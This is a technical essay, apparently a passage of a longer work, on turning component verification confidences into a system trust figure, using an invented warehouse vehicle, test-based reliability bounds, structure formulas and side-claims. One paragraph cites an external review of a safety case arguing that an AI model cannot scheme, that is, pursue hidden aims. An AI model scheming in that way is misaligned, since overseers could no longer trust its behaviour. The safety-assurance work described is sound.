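# Combining confidence in components into one measure of trust in a system

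## What component confidence and system trust mean

Machines that act on their own usually contain more than one part that makes decisions. A car may have software that plans the route, other software that steers, a circuit that can cut the power and a person who supervises them all. Each of these is a controller, a part of a system (software, hardware or human) that decides actions based on what it observes. Engineers tend to verify controllers one at a time, using proof, testing or analysis to try to show that each meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Verification seldom ends in certainty, so the people who judge the result often assign a component confidence, which is the probability, given the evidence, that the claim made for that component is true. Whoever has to approve or run the machine wants a claim about the whole machine (the system claim) and one number for that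 claim (the system trust figure). The difficulty is choosing among several ways to calculate the system trust figure from the component confidences.

Take an invented example, a vehicle that moves pallets around a warehouse. It has five controllers, and a different team verified each one.

| Controller | Form | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | hardware circuit | cuts the motor whenever the bumper touches something | 0.99 |
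| Speed limiter | software | keeps the vehicle below its speed limit | 0.98 |
| Steering | software | keeps the vehicle inside its marked lane | 0.95 |
| Floor supervisor | human | halts the vehicle when an alarm sounds | 0.95 |
| Obstacle avoidance | neural network | keeps a set distance from people and racks | 0.90 |

The five figures sum to 4.77, average 0.954 and multiply to 0.788. These results measure different things. The sum cannot be a probability because it is greater than one, but the average and the product both look like probabilities. A manager who requires at least 0.9 before letting the vehicle near staff would allow it based on the average but not the product. Doubt, which is one minus confidence, is 0.046 for the average and more than four times as large, 0.212, for the product. Which number should be the system trust figure, if any, depends on what the system claim is,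 how the vehicle depends on its controllers, and whether the controllers' claims tend to be true or false together. These terms need fixed definitions before anyone can settle the question.

### What verifying a controller delivers

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) treat a controller as a function from observations to actions. Their work includes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor, which they describe in more detail in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. A neural network takes in the distance to the pipe, the vehicle's heading relative to it and information about obstacles, and outputs commands to the actuators. The group modelled the vehicle and its surroundings, then used a verification tool to work out which states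 the model could reach and to check that the mission requirements held in them.

The group proved that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold. One is that the real vehicle responds to a command within a fixed error of what the model predicts. Another is that the perception component, a neural network too complex to include in the model, reads distance and heading correctly to within a fixed error. A strong current can break the first assumption, and dust in the water can break the second. The proof is then still valid, but it no longer applies to the vehicle in the water. The vehicle may still be safe for reasons the proof doesn't cover. The group therefore argues that confidence in the assumptions gives a lower bound on the probability that the mission is on track, provided the engineers have identified all the assumptions that could fail.

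Even very thorough proofs depend on assumptions. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that extends down to its C code, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted. The assumptions include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and no misbehaving devices with direct access to memory. The developers regard a short, explicit list as a strength, because it reduces what a user must take on trust from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces. That seems right, but somebody still has to check those pieces by other means.

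A second reason for doubt is that evidence is finite, which limits testing most. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the standard numbers. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is only about even. Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

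The method itself may also be at fault. A proof checker could contain an error, though the seL4 developers think this much less likely than a failed assumption. They worry more about their treatment of virtual memory, where they had to work out for themselves which conditions the proof needed, and where the checker does not ensure that their list is complete. Testing has a similar weakness, because it relies on an oracle, a way to judge whether each outcome is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, imagine an oracle that engineers validated against the previous version of a system. That validation provides no evidence about any requirements that have changed since. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call the general problem "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

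### Confidence, reliability and trust

A claim is a statement about the system and its environment that is either true or false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Given evidence E, confidence in a claim C is P(C | E), and doubt is 1 − P(C | E). *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) similarly defines confidence as an agent's degree of belief in the assessment that verification produced, and requires that confidence in an assessment and confidence in its negation sum to one. Not every number that engineers call "confidence" has this meaning; a neural network's confidence score, for example, may not.

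Although the estimates are subjective, Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to reach them by consensus and rational methods, and to combine them with measurements where there are any. The steering controller in the warehouse either meets its requirement or does not, and the 0.95 is how sure the assessors are that it does. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the world, is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission.

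Confidence is how sure an assessor is that a claim about a component is true, while reliability describes how the component behaves. The two are easy to confuse because both are probabilities and both tend to be close to one. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish them with the example of a claim that a software component fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the component has to act. An assessor might be 99% confident that this claim is true, and more testing can raise that confidence without any change to the component.

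The two numbers do meet when someone has to predict what will happen on the next demand. Let *y* be the claimed upper limit on the failure rate and *x* the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the component then fails with probability at most *y*. With probability *x* the claim is false, and in the worst case the component is then certain to fail. So the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

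(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For a claimed rate of 0.001 and a confidence of 99%, the bound is about 0.011, eleven times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. An assessor who needs to guarantee at most one failure in 1,000, and who can argue for a rate of one in 10,000, must be at least 99.91% confident in the argument. The bound is conservative, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, because few false claims mean certain failure. They also note that milder assumptions are harder to defend.

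They also ran a small experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety function described in a public case study. Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than one in 100 demands. However, the average failure rate implied by their judgements was 0.01, exactly at that limit, because the remaining 10% of their belief covered some much worse rates. With so few experts and only one system, this is more an illustration than a finding, but it shows that experts can be highly confident in a claim even when the failure rate they expect only just meets it.

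Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Psychologists have mostly studied it as a state of mind. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. They also quote the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects these accounts by describing how a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, then forms an intention to rely or not to rely.

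When combining confidence figures, trusting a system means deciding to rely on it. A system trust figure informs that decision, which also depends on the stakes. A figure of 0.95 might be high enough for a vehicle that can at worst dent a pallet, but far too low for one that carries passengers. People sometimes rely on a system too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

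### Calibration and independence

An assessor's confidences are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about ninety of every hundred claims held at 0.9 turn out to be true. A single case cannot show whether a confidence is calibrated. If the obstacle-avoidance controller turns out not to meet its requirement, that does not make the 0.90 wrong, since one claim in ten at that level should fail. In a safety-critical system, a confidence that is too low causes false alarms, while one that is too high causes missed alarms, which are more dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues built a separate measure of error for overconfidence.

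Two claims are independent when learning that one is true or false does not change the probability of the other. For example, a faulty relay in the emergency stop is no reason to trust the floor supervisor's reactions less. The probability that claims A and B both hold is always P(A) × P(B | A), which becomes P(A) × P(B) if they are independent. Claims about real components are often not independent. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that one blurry sonar image can make several assumptions about the underwater vehicle fail at once. The obstacle detector can miss a real obstacle or report one that does not exist, and the distance it reports is then likely to be meaningless too.

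Two things are conditionally independent if they are independent once some further fact is known. Suppose steering and obstacle avoidance in the warehouse share a camera. A fault in the steering is then a reason to doubt the obstacle avoidance too, because the lens may be dirty. But if we already know the lens is clean, the steering fault may not be a reason to doubt the obstacle avoidance.

### Who needs a system trust figure

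Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report cites critics who hold that numerical estimates of confidence convey a false sense of precision, and it gives one example in favor of numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had serious qualitative worries about a seal in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that understated how much was unknown. Neither case settles the matter, but they suggest that a number is useful when people know what it is a probability of, and hazardous otherwise.

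Assessors and regulators are the most regular users of a single measure of trust in a system. Safety standards in aviation, industrial electronics and cars sort components into levels by the risk they pose, and demand evidence that costs less to produce at the lower levels. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an estimate of confidence helps an assessor make those reductions rationally and see where in a long argument more evidence would help most. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with structured arguments that an advanced AI system is safe, describes the probabilistic method from Assurance 2.0 as a reasonable choice when the logic of the case has already passed a separate check and a rough figure is enough.

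Operators can use the figure to reduce the testing they do before putting a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assessor who is 95% confident, based on a system's design and construction, that it contains no faults. Running the system for *n* hours without failure then supports a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without failure, whereas testing alone would give an even chance of *n* more. If the first year of service will total 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin, and the experience of that year then supports the next. These predictions assume that the future will be like the past, so software updates and new environments need separate arguments.

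The last user is a run-time monitor, which recalculates confidence in the verification assumptions as observations come in. When the confidence falls too low, the system can switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a human for help. The monitor's figure covers the present moment rather than a design's years of service, as the regulator's does, and no one reviews it before the system acts. The rule for combining the component figures therefore determines what the system does. On the warehouse vehicle, a monitor set to hand over control below 0.8 would do so immediately if it multiplied the five confidences, but would let the vehicle keep driving if it averaged them.

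## Putting the component figures on one scale

The warehouse monitor's calculation only makes sense if the five confidences it multiplies or averages are the same kind of number, and they may not be. If a manager asks five teams how confident they are in their controllers, one might give the probability that a claim is true, another a success rate per demand, another a confidence level from a statistical test, and another a grade out of ten, divided by ten. If the form has only one box for the answer, the manager can't tell which kind of number each team gave.

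The first step is to find out what each figure measures and convert it to a common scale. That scale can be either the probability that the component's claim is true or the probability that the component fails on the next demand, as long as every figure uses the same one. Some figures are easy to convert, some need more information from the team, and some can't be converted.

### Claims and success rates

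The emergency stop's 0.99 could be either the probability that a claim is true or a success rate. If it is the probability of a claim, the assessors are 99% sure that the circuit cuts the motor whenever the bumper touches something, and the chance of any failure is at most 1%, however many touches there are. If it is a success rate, the circuit fails on about one touch in a hundred, so the claim that it always cuts the motor is false. The chance of at least one failure in 100 independent touches is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

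To turn a success rate into the probability of a claim, an assessor needs a claim with a threshold, such as "the circuit works on at least 98 touches in 100", and must know what data the rate came from. Suppose the 0.99 on the form came from 99 successes in 100 tests. An assessor who started by treating all possible rates as equally likely (a uniform prior) would then give the claim a probability of only about 0.60, although 0.99 is correct as the observed success rate.

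### What a confidence level refers to

Suppose the steering team ran 59 tests, each a trip along a marked lane, and the vehicle stayed in its lane every time. These results don't prove that it always will. The usual approach, which the mathematician Leemis also takes, is to treat the tests as independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. If that chance is *r*, the probability of 59 successes in a row is *r*⁵⁹. For *r* = 0.95, this is about 0.048. A controller with a reliability of 0.95 or worse would therefore pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time, so the team can report a reliability of at least 0.95 at 95% confidence. Passing 58 out of 58 tests would not be enough, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

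Of the two 0.95s in that report, one is a reliability and the other is a confidence level, and neither means much without the other. The same 59 tests also support a reliability of 0.90 at 99.8% confidence, or 0.99 at 45%. If a team reports only "95% confidence", readers can't tell which reliability it applies to.

A 95% confidence level means that a team using the method on many controllers will set the reliability bound too high at most 5% of the time. The bound and confidence level together don't give the probability that this particular steering controller is at least 95% reliable. To get that, an assessor has to add a prior, meaning what they believed about the controller's reliability before the tests. With a uniform prior, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95.4%, almost the same as the confidence level.

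This near-agreement is probably why people use the two interchangeably. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) conclude that a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure has only a 0.01 probability of having a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 demands. Reaching this conclusion takes 4,602 demands with a uniform prior and 4,603 without a prior.

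With other priors the gap can be wide. Suppose an assessor believes that one steering controller in ten has a reliability of 0.96 and the other nine have 0.94. After 59 successes, the probability that the tested controller has the higher reliability is only about 28%, though the team can still truthfully report 95% confidence. This prior is contrived, but an assessor who has seen many bad controllers might hold a similar one.

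Both calculations also depend on how the team ran the tests. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists the conditions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. The test demands must resemble those in operation, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect every failure. The standard also requires more than 100 tests, so 59 would not satisfy it.

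### Combining bounds from component tests

Suppose the obstacle-avoidance team also ran 59 tests without a failure, and the vehicle needs both controllers. The vehicle is then an all-needed system, one whose claim holds only if every component's claim holds. Multiplying the two reliability bounds gives a lower bound of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 for the system, but we still need to work out the confidence in that bound.

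By Bonferroni's inequality, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each bound is too high at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time. The manager can therefore report their product, 0.9025, at 90% confidence. To keep 95% confidence overall, each team would have to calculate its bound at 97.5% confidence, which would lower the bounds to about 0.939 and their product to 0.882.

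These figures are much too cautious. If the controllers fail independently, the reliability of the pair is *R* = *r*₁*r*₂. The probability that both pass all their tests is *r*₁⁵⁹ × *r*₂⁵⁹, which is *R*⁵⁹. This is the same formula as for a single controller with 59 tests, so the pair also has a reliability of at least about 0.95 at 95% confidence. If *R* were only the multiplied figure of 0.9025, the chance of two clean records would be about 0.0024, so that figure is a bound at 99.8% confidence.

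Multiplying the bounds amounts to assuming that both controllers are as bad as their test results plausibly allow. Either one could be that bad and still pass by luck, but for both to pass, both would have to be lucky. Bonferroni's inequality doesn't account for this because it only counts the cases in which both bounds hold. The product can still be a correct bound when one of the individual bounds is wrong, since the other controller may be much better than its own bound.

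Known success rates can be multiplied when failures are independent, but multiplying lower bounds on those rates does not give a lower bound at the same confidence level. The error grows with the number of components. If all five warehouse controllers had each passed 59 tests, the multiplied bound would be 0.774, while the exact bound would still be about 0.95.

Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, in *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, credit this result to Mirnyi and Solovyev (1964) and illustrate it by imagining the tested parts assembled into complete systems. With 59 of each part there are 59 systems, and none would have failed, provided that assembly does not make the parts worse. If one team tested 1,000 parts and another tested 59, there are still only 59 complete systems, and the other 941 parts add nothing. The least-tested component therefore sets the bound, so a manager with money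 for more tests should spend it on that component.

When some tests fail, the calculation is harder. The general method comes from Buehler, who in 1957 worked out the shortest one-sided intervals for the product of two small probabilities. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) describes the method for systems with more parts. The analyst ranks every possible set of test results from best to worst, and then finds all the combinations of component reliabilities that would give results at least as good as the observed ones with a probability of at least 5%. The lowest system reliability among those combinations is the 95% bound. Harris and Soms prove that, for a given ranking, no valid bound can be higher.

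The method is hard to compute by hand for more than two components, so engineers often use a shortcut from Lindstrom and Madden. It treats the system as one imaginary component with as many tests as the least-tested real component and enough failures to match the system's estimated failure rate. Suppose obstacle avoidance failed once in its 59 tests and steering never did. The imaginary component then has one failure in 59 tests, and the 95% bound drops from 0.95 to about 0.92.

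Harris and Soms show that the shortcut is exact when the number of imaginary failures is whole and conservative otherwise, at least for the rankings they examine. In one example, three components were tested 10, 12 and 30 times. The second failed three times and the others never failed, which is equivalent to 2.5 failures in ten tests. The shortcut gives a 90% bound of 0.500, and the optimal bound is no higher than 0.525.

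*Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (2025) describes Buehler's method as limited to pass/fail data and simple structures, because the computation becomes heavy as systems grow more complex. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples in which the interval gets longer as the estimated reliability rises, contrary to what most people would expect. Neither problem arises when there are no failures.

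The assumption that components fail independently is a more serious concern, though it matters very little for a system that needs every component. Bishop and Povyakalo drop the assumption and look for the worst arrangement of failures that still fits the test results. At 95% confidence, their upper bound on the system's failure probability is ln(20)/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests on the least-tested component. For 59 tests that is 0.051, so the reliability is at least 0.949. The worst case puts all the failure probability in the least-tested component, so the bound doesn't depend on how the others fail.

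The result is different if either controller alone can keep the vehicle safe. If each has passed 59 tests without a failure and their failures are independent, the formula in Gnedenko and colleagues gives a system failure probability of at most about 0.0006 at 95% confidence. Without assuming independence, Bishop and Povyakalo get about 0.025, roughly forty times higher, because a single shared fault could make both controllers fail at once.

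Testing the assembled system would avoid some of these problems and make better use of the tests. Testing five controllers 59 times each takes 295 tests, and 295 tests of the whole vehicle without a failure would support a reliability of about 0.99. But whole systems are often unavailable for testing. Bishop and Povyakalo mention the computerised protection systems at two British nuclear power stations, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, where testers could have the hardware for only one component.

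### From a confident claim to a chance of failure

The bound from Bloomfield and colleagues, *x* + *y* − *xy*, converts a figure from one common scale to the other. For the claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, held at 99% confidence, it gives about 0.011. If an assessor is sure that the true failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed one, they can assign the 1% doubt to a failure rate of 0.1 instead of to certain failure, which lowers the bound to about 0.002.

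Testing is a more convincing way to lower the bound. A component that was certain to fail would fail its first test, so even one success rules out the worst case. Bishop and colleagues calculate the bound after testing for two assessors. Both start out 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005, and the second also gives a 50% probability to the component having no faults. The table shows the highest failure probability on the next demand that is consistent with each set of beliefs.

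| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

Fifty successful demands bring the figure almost down to the claimed rate. After that, an assessor with no stated belief in perfection gains almost nothing, because the worst case puts 99% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 0.0005, and further successes cannot lower that rate. Bishop and colleagues think this is too pessimistic to represent real experts' beliefs. They suggest that an expert who has seen a very simple design and some formal verification may find it natural to say that the designers might have got it completely right. That claim is easier to defend than a precise probability for some tiny failure rate.

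The converted figure is for one demand only. In the earlier example of 99% confidence in one failure per 1,000 demands, the worst-case chance of surviving 100 demands is 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, because the component is either as good as claimed or not, and this doesn't change between demands. Treating the converted figure of 0.011 as a known failure rate would instead give 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assumption that is conservative for one measure may not be conservative for another, so the assessor has to redo the calculation for the number of demands that the system claim covers.

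### Ratings and raw scores

Grades are harder to convert because the distances between them may mean nothing. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens divided measurement scales into four types. A nominal scale only names things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale also puts them in order. On an interval scale equal steps are equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens argued people should use only statistics that stay the same under any equally legitimate way of assigning the numbers. For example, a conclusion about length should not depend on whether someone measured in inches or centimetres.

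Any relabelling of an ordinal scale is legitimate if it keeps the order. Suppose an inspector grades controllers 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the best. One vehicle has two controllers graded 1 and 3, and another has two graded 2, so both average 2. If the inspector relabels the top grade as 5, the controllers and their order are unchanged, but the first vehicle now averages 3 while the second still averages 2. Multiplying the grades also gives results that depend on the labels. The products are 3 and 4 with the old labels, which puts the second vehicle ahead, and 5 and 4 with the new ones, which puts the first ahead. Comparing each vehicle's lowest grade puts the second ahead with either set of labels. In a system that needs all its components, the lowest grade at least shows where to look for trouble.

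In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that the current use of Stevens's rules does not address criticisms as old as the rules and ignores decades of progress in data analysis. They may be right that scale types are a poor guide to statistics in general. But the two vehicles still change places when a grade is given a different number, so anyone who averages grades needs a reason for the spacing between them.

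Sometimes a common scale exists. IEC 61508 defines its safety integrity levels by failure probability, so a level 2 function that acts on demand should fail on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands. A level can therefore be converted to a probability, but taking the middle of the band can be too generous. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor who thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, in the middle of level 2, but that it could be much worse. If the assessor's confidence in level 2 or better falls below about 67%, the average failure rate is in level 1. Some assessors already allow for this by treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2.

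A grade with no such definition can be converted to a probability only by using records of past outcomes. If 92 of the last 100 controllers with a grade of 3 met their requirements, then 0.92 is a reasonable starting figure for the next one, as long as it is the same sort of controller. A neural network's raw score also needs such records. At a score of 0.90 for "no obstacle ahead", one network may be right 97% of the time and another only 70%, so the score has to be recalibrated against outcomes before it can be used as a probability. Even then, the probability applies to one camera image, while the claim for the obstacle-avoidance controller covers every person and rack that the vehicle will meet.

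### What to ask about a figure

Most of these problems come to light if the person combining the figures puts a few questions to whoever supplied them:

- What statement is the number about, and what would show that statement to be false?
- Is it a rate? If so, what counts as one demand, and how many demands does the system claim cover?
- If it came from tests, how many were there, how many failed, and were they like the work the component will do? The raw counts are worth more than a bound, since the exact methods for combining components need them.
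- If it is a confidence level, what bound goes with it?
- If it is someone's judgement, had they already seen the test results? An assessor who adds those results again would count them twice.
- How badly could the component behave if the claim is false?
- If it is a grade or a model's score, how often have components or predictions with that value turned out well? If nobody knows, the figure should stay out of the arithmetic.

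## Stating how the system claim depends on the components

Suppose every figure on the manager's form is now the probability that a component's claim is true. Before anyone multiplies or averages these figures, they have to write down how the system claim depends on the component claims. A logical formula is the clearest way to do this. Let Stop, Speed, Steer, Super and Avoid stand for the claims about the emergency stop, speed limiter, steering, floor supervisor and obstacle avoidance. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", including the case where both hold.

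### Structure formulas

If the warehouse vehicle is an all-needed system, its formula is

System = Stop ∧ Speed ∧ Steer ∧ Super ∧ Avoid.

If any one controller could keep the vehicle safe by itself, the formula is

System = Stop ∨ Speed ∨ Steer ∨ Super ∨ Avoid,

and the system claim fails only if all five component claims fail. Between these two are k-out-of-n systems, which need at least k of their n component claims to hold. The table shows what the same five confidences give under each structure if the claims are independent.

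| Structure | System trust figure | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All five needed | 0.788 | 0.212 |
| At least four of five | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| At least three of five | 0.9994 | 0.0006 |
| Any one suffices | 0.99999995 | 0.00000005 |

The doubt in the first row is more than four million times the doubt in the last. The last row is clearly wrong for this vehicle, because an alert floor supervisor does not make up for steering that lets it drift out of its lane. Even in a system where one part can make up for another, redundant parts often fail together, so a doubt that small would be hard to believe.

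Systems that vote are the usual k-out-of-n case. Suppose the vehicle had three obstacle detectors, A, B and C, and stopped whenever two of them agreed that something was in the way. It would then need two working detectors, so

System = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C).

If each detector's claim has confidence *p* and the claims are independent, the probability that at least two of the three are true is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 0.972 for *p* = 0.90. The three pairs of claims each have a probability of 0.81, but they are not independent, because each detector belongs to two of them. Treating them as independent is an easy mistake, and it gives 0.993, which leaves only a quarter of the correct doubt. Whenever a claim appears more than once in a formula, the analyst has to work through the cases.

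Most real systems mix these structures, and the mixture depends on the exact wording of the system claim. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle never injures anyone. At low speed a touch does no harm as long as the motor then cuts out, so the emergency stop can back up the obstacle avoidance:

System = Speed ∧ Steer ∧ (Avoid ∨ Stop).

This gives 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.01), or about 0.930. If the claim is instead that the vehicle never touches anyone, the emergency stop does not help, because it acts only after contact. The formula becomes Speed ∧ Steer ∧ Avoid, and the result drops to 0.838. A manager who requires 0.9 would therefore accept the vehicle only under the first claim.

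Neither formula includes the floor supervisor. Super covers only what the supervisor does when an alarm sounds, and none of the five claims covers whether an alarm will sound. With a sixth claim, Alarm, the bracket could become Avoid ∨ Stop ∨ (Alarm ∧ Super).

Engineers often draw these relationships instead of writing formulas, and a drawing can hide their logical structure. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) discusses Goal Structuring Notation, which shows a safety argument as boxes and arrows. It notes that when a claim is split into sub-claims, experts must judge for themselves how the sub-claims combine logically. Two experts could therefore calculate different confidence values, 0.788 and 0.99999995, from the same five boxes.

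Another approach is to work out the dependencies from the flow of data. In *Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks*, Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025) link each component of a self-driving car to the components that supply its inputs. The route planner, for example, depends on the map and on the software that locates the car. They assume that the exchange of data fully describes the dependencies, although their framework accepts other kinds. A diagram of data flows would miss a dependency in the warehouse if the steering and the speed limiter exchanged no data but ran off the same battery.

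### Are the component claims enough?

The all-needed formula is only useful if the component claims entail the system claim, meaning that whenever they are all true, it must be true too. Sometimes a proof can settle this. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives the example of a claim that event *a* always precedes event *b*, which follows from the claims that *a* precedes *c* and *c* precedes *b*, whatever the events are. Murphy et al. call an argument "supported" when every step is sound in this way and every piece of evidence is adequate for its claim.

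If the component claims entail the system claim but not the reverse, the probability that all the component claims hold is only a lower bound on the system trust figure, as confidence in the assumptions was for the underwater vehicle. For an exact figure, the system claim must also entail the component claims. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which deals with AI agents built on language models, requires this stronger relationship. Its example splits an agent's success at fixing a bug into two claims, that the bug is gone and that the fix introduced no new defects, which are each necessary and together sufficient. However, a language model does the splitting, so the exactness of the figure depends on how well the model splits the claim. The warehouse vehicle doesn't meet the stronger condition, because its speed limiter could fail in an empty aisle without hurting anyone.

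A practical test for a physical machine is to try to describe a day on which every component claim holds and someone still gets hurt. For the warehouse vehicle this is not difficult:

- **Interfaces and interactions.** A person stands at the edge of the lane. Obstacle avoidance turns the wheels away, and steering turns them back towards the middle. Each team verified its controller with the other one switched off.
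- **The specification.** Obstacle avoidance keeps a set distance from people and racks, but the set distance may be too short. A ladder is neither a person nor a rack.
- **The operating environment.** Someone mops the floor, and the vehicle takes twice as long to stop.
- **The verification tool.** The steering and speed-limiter teams used the same tool, which contains an error. Both claims may still be true, but the confidence in them is too high.

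The first three need extra claims in the formula, while the fourth can be added as a claim about the tool if the teams did not already allow for it in their figures. Adding four claims, each with confidence 0.99, would lower the all-needed figure from 0.788 to 0.757. The earlier figure was too high because it was calculated as if all four were certain, so the drop does not mean the vehicle has become less safe.

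### Side-claims

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby use a side-claim to state that the decomposition of a claim into sub-claims is valid. Wherever possible, they want steps to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims guarantee the main claim, rather than inductive, meaning that they only support it. For example, they divide the claim that a testing process is sound into sub-claims that the oracle is sound, that the procedure is sound, and that the testers tested the actual software. These guarantee a sound process only if nothing else can make it unsound, so a side-claim states that there are no other threats. This side-claim needs its own evidence, much as a hazard analysis does.

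A part-by-part argument about a system needs evidence that the list of parts is complete and that the claim distributes over them, meaning that it is true of the whole if it is true of every part. Many claims do not distribute. For example, if a vehicle's five controllers each respond within 0.2 seconds but act one after another, the vehicle may take a full second to respond.

If W is the side-claim, the all-needed argument becomes

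Stop ∧ Speed ∧ Steer ∧ Super ∧ Avoid ∧ W ⇒ System,

where ⇒ means "entails". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats W as one more claim in the calculation, so a side-claim held at 0.95 would lower the figure from 0.788 to 0.749. Early in a project there may be no good side-claim to write. Bloomfield and Rushby then suggest a placeholder, "something missing here", with no evidence behind it. Developers can give it a confidence of 1% and run the numbers to see which gaps matter most.

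*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes gaps like these in an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme (pursue hidden aims). The reviewers found missing side-claims, an incomplete top-level claim and inadequately defined terms. They also objected to an argument from alternatives, in which any one branch would be enough. Reviewers can check the logic before they have the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example, about a company called RobotCorp, in which an early draft is judged only on whether the main claim would follow if all the assumptions, side-claims and evidence held up.

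*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to decompose a system, so developers can't easily ensure that they have covered every relevant concern. This criticism is fair, because a side-claim requires someone to justify that the list is complete but doesn't help them complete it.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives a reason to expect gaps in any list of components. She argues that safety is an emergent property. It arises from how a system's parts work together in a particular setting, so even a reliable part can't be called safe by itself.

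An emergency stop that cuts the motor on contact is safe on a level floor. On a ramp, if the brakes need power from the motor circuit, the vehicle may roll back into someone behind it, even though the circuit worked perfectly. Inspecting the circuit alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal that the vehicle operates on a ramp. A part can also fail without causing danger, as when obstacle avoidance halts the vehicle for a shadow.

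Leveson therefore starts from the whole system and works down. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and map what controls what and with what feedback. For each command, they then ask whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

Major accidents give her argument some support. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions among components that meet their requirements, though the requirements themselves may be faulty. They say such interactions, sometimes together with a component fault, contributed to accidents including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes. They also say that engineers often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and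 organisations around the machine.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned to enter the atmosphere and sent no further signals. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a special review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the most likely cause of the loss was a software error that shut down the descent engines too early.

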